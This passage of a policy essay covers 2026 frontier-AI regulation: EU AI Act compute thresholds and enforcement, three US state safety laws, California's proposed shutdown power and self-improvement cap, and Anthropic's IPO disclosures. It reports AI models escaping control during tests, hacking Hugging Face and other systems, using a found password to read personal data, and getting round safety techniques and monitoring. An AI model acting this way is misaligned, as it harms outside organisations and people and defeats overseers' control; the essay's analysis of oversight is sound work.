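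Distillation is harder to deal with. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates two trillion tokens of text and a 20-billion-parameter model is trained on them. Generating the text takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations and training on it takes 2.4 × 10²³. The total is less than a fifth of the threshold, yet the small model may acquire much of what the large one can do.

Compute used for inference doesn't count toward the threshold. A model below it may solve much harder problems if a customer pays for it to reason 100 times longer, but its training compute stays the same.

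Training methods also improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take an eighth as much two years later. In an early example from January 2025, DeepSeek used V3 as the base for a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests.

The rules for modified models have a similar gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a company could generally do it without taking on those duties.

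Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support fixed thresholds. The same year, AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely. I find their defence convincing for very large models. A regulator can learn a model's training compute before anybody can test what the model does, and the threshold spares thousands of small developers the paperwork. The threshold is much less useful for finding small dangerous models, which the Commission or its experts have to identify themselves.

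### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act states its duties in a few lines. Independent experts turned them into detailed steps in a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its framework three months earlier. The signatory then defines risk levels, decides in advance which are acceptable, and tests the model against them. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or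 the signatory cannot find anyone qualified.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company must stop developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. As written, this resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew from its own policy seven months after signing the Code. Under the Code, too, the company chooses the criteria, but a regulator can now ask it to justify them.

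The company must also protect the model from theft, including by insiders. Two months before the Code appeared, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers.

A company should give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and tests by the time it releases the model. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. Google's first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, published before the Code existed, came 16 business days after the launch. The Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

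It also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident that a model has caused or probably caused:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

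Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had all signed the Code by early August 2025, but no large Chinese developer had. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. It must still meet the Act's other duties and show the AI Office how it does so without the Code.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He predicted that it would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European businesses that build on it, and pointed to a letter from more than 40 large European companies asking to delay the rules.

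The Commission replied that companies outside the Code would have to prove their compliance in other ways and might face closer scrutiny. That answers the complaint about uncertainty fairly well, since a company that refuses the agreed method knows less about what the regulator will accept. Kaplan's point about scope was better, because the Act requires testing but does not set the Code's deadlines or its detailed terms for outside evaluators. Some duties were also awkward for Meta because it had let anybody download its Llama models and could not recall the copies.

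Google signed the Code despite sharing some of Meta's worries. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. Refusing to sign the Code did not exempt Meta from the Act, so the company mainly gained the freedom to choose how to comply.

### From informal talks to formal requests

The AI Office prefers to start with technical meetings with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the "first tool of choice". If these meetings fail, the office can demand information, examine a model, order a company to reduce risks, impose a fine, or have the model restricted or taken off the market.

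The break-in at Hugging Face became public less than two weeks before these powers began. By 31 July the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

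Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The EU asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they watch for misuse after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the requests to these companies covered safety and security too, so it is unclear how many received the safety questions.

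On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The following month, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

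In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

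### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish either company. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts raised the same question after Google disclosed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test.

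People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act offers some support for this, because a developer has to notify the Commission about a large model while it is still in training, which would make little sense if the duties began only at release. The exemption is also hard to apply to a model that the company was already selling in Europe when it ran the test.

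The difficult case is a research model that the company never plans to release, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and nobody planned for these models to get out. If a court accepted the lawyers' reading, the most dangerous stage of a model's lifecycle could be largely outside the EU's main AI law.

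### Fines, staff and the Digital Omnibus

The maximum fine for a developer of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, 3% would be $390 million, or about 1% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Losing the European market would cost far more, so the power to recall a model is the stronger threat. It is also the power a regulator would find hardest to use against a product that many European businesses depend on.

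The AI Office is small for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety across the whole office at 40. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reported that the Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

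In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify these claims, including compute figures. Verification matters most near the threshold, where whether the safety duties apply can depend on the developer's own calculation.

The Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the Act in July 2026, left the duties for these models in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in hiring, to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also added the ban on nudification tools. An older provision gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August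 2025.

### What companies have changed

The Act has produced more reporting to regulators. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI announced its role the day after tracing the attack to its own models, and the Code allows five days to report a serious breach.

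Compliance was poor where nobody could yet enforce it. The duty to summarise training data began in August 2025, but by August 2026 many developers had published only a sketchy summary or none. Some had also ignored informal questions about copyright and then received formal ones.

The evidence on safety frameworks is weaker. Many developers had written or promised one before the Act became law. The Code may have made some frameworks more thorough, but companies give the full versions to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders cannot compare them. The Code also did not cause OpenAI's first pause in training, which ended before the first formal request went out.

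There is also no good evidence that these duties have delayed European releases. Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU in 2024, before the duties began, and its main dispute with European regulators was about using personal data for training. In May 2026 Commission officials were still planning to ask Anthropic to make Mythos available in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic was withholding the model from nearly everyone at the time, so there is little reason to blame the Act.

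## Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have also passed safety laws that use training compute to identify the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits starting a year later. All three laws require these developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations under which the state would set the standards itself.

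### Which companies the laws cover

The threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, and compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training counts towards it. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach it, compared with three days for the EU's. Meta's Llama 3.1 is above the EU's threshold but below the states'. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed the states' threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. It also says the laws apply to any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people in those states can use.

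The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table compares the rules for them. For SB 53, it uses the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. For the newer laws, it uses summaries by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

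| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Staff who handle critical safety risks | None | Yes, with anonymous internal reporting |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
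| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 also gives smaller frontier developers some duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic facts about each new model, but its fines apply only to large developers.

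### How a company's promise becomes law

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The Act does not specify how dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold or how good the safeguards must then be, but it does require the company to follow its own framework.

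Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that two outside teams will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before the company releases it. If the company releases a model when only one team has finished, the attorney general can sue it for breaking the framework. A rival that promises only to "consider outside testing where appropriate" could release a model with no outside testing and probably break no promise, despite taking less care.

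Other parts of the Act make this tactic less attractive. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part, so the rival would have to disclose that no outsider had tested the model. A large developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But the Act lets a company rewrite a promise that has become burdensome. The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification.

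Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legal document, as Anthropic did by writing a separate framework for California. A legal duty to keep promises gives a company's lawyers a reason to limit them, and the most careful companies have the most promises to cut.

California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU's law in covering models that a company uses only internally. Its definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes risks from developing, storing and using a model. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

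### What counts as an incident

In practice, SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident limits reporting more than the 15-day deadline does. There are four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident;
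- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A company would therefore owe no report for a theft of its weights alone, even if the thief was a foreign government.

California concluded that the July break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI's models had attacked another company without permission, but there is no sign that they injured anyone or caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage. The fourth category comes closest, since the models got past OpenAI's controls, but it also requires deception. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt.

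Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had first proposed a tougher bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and Pho reports that Wiener considers it a mistake to have chosen a narrower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying then weakened SB 53 too.

### The first year of SB 53

The public cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. The attorney general will start summarising whistleblower reports at the same time.

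The best-known complaint came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that also criticised Anthropic's new policy. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company was treating as High for cybersecurity, without safeguards its framework required against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had complied with the law. The complaint used SB 53 as intended, by comparing a company's conduct with its written promise. But OpenAI had also written the ambiguous sentence, and a court would have to decide what that sentence meant before it could find a violation.

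The Midas Project cannot take that question to court itself. Only California's attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53 when a company breaks its safety framework, and Illinois also leaves fines to its attorney general. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, let the NAACP sue xAI over its turbines in Southaven.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). SB 53 leaves a company's duties under other laws in place, so an incident too small to report can still lead to a lawsuit.

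Some of the evidence for such cases will have to come from employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still applies to an engineer outside that group who reports a violation of the Act. The gap is widest for an employee outside the group who sees a serious danger that breaks no law, which is quite possible when companies write their own rules.

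### What a fine costs

In 2025 OpenAI took in about $1.5 million an hour. At that rate, it would take 40 minutes to bring in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, and two hours to bring in $3 million, the maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois. The EU's maximum fine for OpenAI would be 390 times California's.

The state fines are also small compared with the revenue a company could lose by waiting. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI took in about $1 billion every four weeks. If skipping four weeks of promised tests raised sales by 1% of that amount, the company would gain $10 million and risk a $1 million fine. Several violations could multiply the penalty. But SB 53 does not specify whether a failure that lasts for months counts as one violation or as a new one each day, whereas the Clean Air Act sets its penalties by the day.

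The fine still has some value as a court's official finding that a company broke its own safety policy. Customers, insurers and plaintiffs in other cases would notice such a finding, and a company preparing to go public would have particular reason to avoid one.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It was the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It otherwise largely follows the California and New York laws. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication of the results.

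Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work. An auditor could check test records to see whether a company ran the evaluations in its framework, which an outsider reading a system card cannot do. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that companies must also publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form, which should make models easier to compare.

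However, the auditor checks compliance with the company's own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this criticism of a similar audit that OpenAI proposed for federal law. Khan argues that such an audit doesn't test whether a public report is complete or whether the company was right to redact parts of it. She suggests that companies file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator.

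Concerns from Anthropic and others led to late amendments, according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper. Legislators clarified who could conduct audits, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and added that private citizens could not sue. The clarifications were reasonable, since an auditor with access to model weights or training methods is a security risk. The delay gives companies another year in which no outsider has a legal right to check their claims.

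California's SB 53 already requires anonymous internal reporting, monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes all three as ways Illinois goes beyond California. The important difference is Illinois's audit requirement.

### California's November recommendations

In September 2026, after the summer's escapes, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the idea of a "kill switch", according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order called for a group of four outside experts, whom state officials consulted when writing an 85-page report. The table compares the report's main proposals, as described by Lost Coast Outpost and in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California,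 2026), with current law.

| Subject | SB 53 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company writes its own | The state sets a baseline for all AI companies |
| Outside testing | The company describes how it uses outside assessors | Mandatory throughout training, development and deployment |
| Auditors | No audit required | The state licenses auditors and considers assigning them to companies |
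| Critical incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours, with wider reporting of incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Current staff who handle critical safety risks | Contractors and former employees too |
| Shutdown | No state power | The state can order one in an emergency, and companies must show they can carry it out |
| AI that develops AI | Summaries of risk from internal use | Companies disclose the compute they use for it, and the state can cap it |

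California would have learned of the Hugging Face break-in under this law only if the law had defined an incident more broadly. The 48-hour deadline alone would not have made the break-in reportable.

Two recent California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, already provide for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, and Newsom's order told agencies to speed up work on both. The proposal for the state to assign auditors addresses a problem that auditors acknowledge. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want the companies to keep working with them.

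The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. It would be too slow to stop most escapes, because officials would first have to learn of the escape and decide it was an emergency, and OpenAI's September escape lasted less than three hours. The power would be more useful against a company that kept selling or running a model for days after a serious incident. For a sudden escape, requiring companies to prove they can shut down their own models would probably help more, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it.

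An emergency power also needs clear limits. A state law could define what counts as an emergency, limit how long an order lasts and give the company a quick appeal, to avoid a repeat of the June order that led Anthropic to cut off every customer. Such a law could do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

The cap on recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the most ambitious proposal and the hardest to define. Some supporters call it a ban, but the governor's office describes it as a power to cap the development and use of self-improving systems. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure RSI. One possible measure is the share of research compute that AI systems use on their own, which Anthropic has estimated for itself. But a company could get round a limit on that share by having a researcher approve each step without really supervising it. Disclosure would at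 least give the state some figures before it had to choose a limit.

The report also proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Researchers outside the companies could then run more experiments without asking a developer for chips.

### Arguments for and against

Supporters mostly argue that companies should not assess their own work. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and one of the four experts, said there was more oversight of a frontier developer's cafeteria than of its models, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special legislative session or use his existing powers. Anthropic was more guarded. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that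 the report advanced the conversation on issues such as independent evaluation.

The case against state-set standards is that they may be out of date by the time officials enforce them. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The institute, a free-market think tank, published it a month before the recommendations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective rules and acting too late could leave the public exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way of collecting evidence for later laws, and says California still needs better evaluators, fuller incident reports and a response to RSI.

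The summer's incidents weaken the argument for collecting evidence first, because the law meant to provide that evidence did not require a report of the most prominent incident. They do not show that California knows what a good safety standard would require. Wider reporting and independent testing would be useful even if the first standards were poor, but a badly chosen cap on research could do real damage. Baseline requirements for all AI companies could also burden small firms that cannot afford constant outside testing, unless the legislature scales the requirements to the risk.

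Another practical difficulty is finding evaluators, because California will compete for them with the companies it wants evaluated. Since helping with the Carnegie report, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has moved to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

### Becerra's pledge

Newsom leaves office in January, so the outcome depends largely on his successor, Xavier Becerra. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that in September neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent would commit to firm AI safety policies. After winning, Becerra called the November report a starting point and said that trust in AI is earned "through verification, not pinky promises". His promise to move quickly with the legislature covered robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real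 shutdown authority", but not the cap on RSI.

On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws the legislature had not yet passed. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). Newsom would like a special session because laws passed in one could take effect immediately. The new legislature meets on 7 December, and Wolffe thinks Becerra would more likely have to call the session.

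### Whether federal law should override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies that want a single national rule still need Congress or the courts.

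On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the common parts of the three state laws into federal law and then bar states from regulating the same frontier safety risks. A federal agency would also evaluate models before release but could not block them. In August, OpenAI called for California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The two positions are compatible if California's law is meant to be the model for the federal one, but if Congress had pre-empted state laws in June, California probably could not have made those changes in August.

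There are good reasons to prefer national rules. The federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no state can match, and a cap set by California would affect people across the country who cannot vote there. Companies also object to following different rules in each state. That burden looks modest so far, because the three laws are similar and a company that reports within 72 hours meets all their ordinary deadlines. The burden would grow if California adopted its own standards and testing rules.

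Khan mainly objects that Congress could override state laws in a day, while the federal tests and trained assessors meant to replace them would take years to build. In the meantime, companies could face weaker rules than they do now. She also warns that courts could spend years deciding which state laws cover "the same frontier safety risks". Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum, which would let states add stricter rules.

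AI companies and their backers have spent heavily to influence whether federal law pre-empts state AI laws. Leading the Future, a political group that favours a single national framework, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that opposes pre-emption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards.

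SB 53 already lets companies avoid duplicate reporting while keeping state enforcement. California's Office of Emergency Services can recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A company can then opt to meet its state reporting duty by following the federal rule, and if it breaks that rule, it violates California law.

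## Anthropic's stock market listing and its delayed training run

Securities law, like state safety laws, made an AI company disclose its risks in 2026. To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to describe its finances, contracts and risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue over misleading statements in one. The company listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later, it announced that it had delayed training its next model for at least six weeks.

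### What Anthropic earns and owes

Two days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $64 billion at the top price. The final total in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) means demand was well above what the company had planned for that week.

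Third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. The table uses figures from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, with the first quarter calculated from the half-year totals.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

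Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion spent on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts, and $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives several possible reasons why growth slowed that quarter, including competition from OpenAI's Astra and the 30-day data retention rule for Fable. The retention rule is a safety measure, so safety may have cost Anthropic some sales.

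The company has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, payable over roughly two decades. The total equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Google's cloud accounts for $121 billion, up almost $7 billion in the week between two versions of the prospectus. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing. That sum and the $81 billion together would cover less than a quarter of the commitments, so future sales have to pay for the rest.

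### Why fixed payments make waiting expensive

Suppose a company takes in $20 billion a quarter and spends $15 billion on compute and $4 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $1 billion. It then delays a release, and revenue falls by a tenth to $18 billion. If it rents compute only as needed, it can cut that bill by a tenth too, and its profit falls by $0.5 billion to $0.5 billion. If fixed contracts require it to pay for the compute whether or not anybody uses it, its profit falls by $2 billion, four times as much, and it loses $1 billion.

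Anthropic has both flexible and long-term computing contracts, and the flexible ones cost more. A company that wants cheaper chips therefore signs longer commitments, each of which makes a later delay more expensive. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can cut their usage fairly quickly. Failing to meet one obligation could also put Anthropic in default on others and threaten its access to computing infrastructure.

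The pressure is strongest on releases, because a model earns nothing until customers can use it. A training delay hurts revenue later, when the next model is released late. Anthropic also has enough cash to survive a bad quarter or two. The risk to safety comes from a long series of releases in which each decision to wait a few weeks threatens the revenue forecast that justified the contracts.

### What the prospectus told investors about safety

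The first version of the prospectus, filed on 26 October, contained 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 for Meta's listing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern.

Some of the more specific warnings are more useful to outsiders. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and the company says this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It thinks the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised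 access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as Mills reported. In one incident, a model gained administrator access with a password it had found, and accessed an individual's personal information.

Anthropic admits in its prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with a warning that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. He also thinks it understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

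In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the filing for including little about risks to everyone else and calls for AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus treats a disaster mainly as a loss to shareholders, which is why the passage on insurance matters to investors. It gives people who own no shares no say in whether the risk is worth taking. Even so, because Anthropic had to keep the filing accurate, it disclosed information that outsiders could use. On 2 November, Anthropic added that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research, and eight days later it said it had met that threshold.

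### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets the board accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but the law sets no standard for how much profit to give up.

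The company's shares separate votes from money. The table follows the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
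| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Even if all the public shareholders wanted faster releases, they could not outvote the founders. They can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduce the value of employees' pay.

The trust elects a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and thinks the trustees are better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. For now, a decision to slow down therefore depends mostly on the seven founders and the staff who support them. Their control protects a cautious decision from impatient investors, but it would also protect a reckless one.

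### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, the evaluator whose heavily redacted report appeared two weeks before the listing, had far more access to Anthropic than readers of the prospectus did. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not get unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

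To find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, METR used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. It compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Current pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
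| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace. The figure for all developers is lower, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, exaggerating its later improvement. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

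AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower because it concerns well-specified tasks, most with clear answers. Models could be improving more slowly at messier work.

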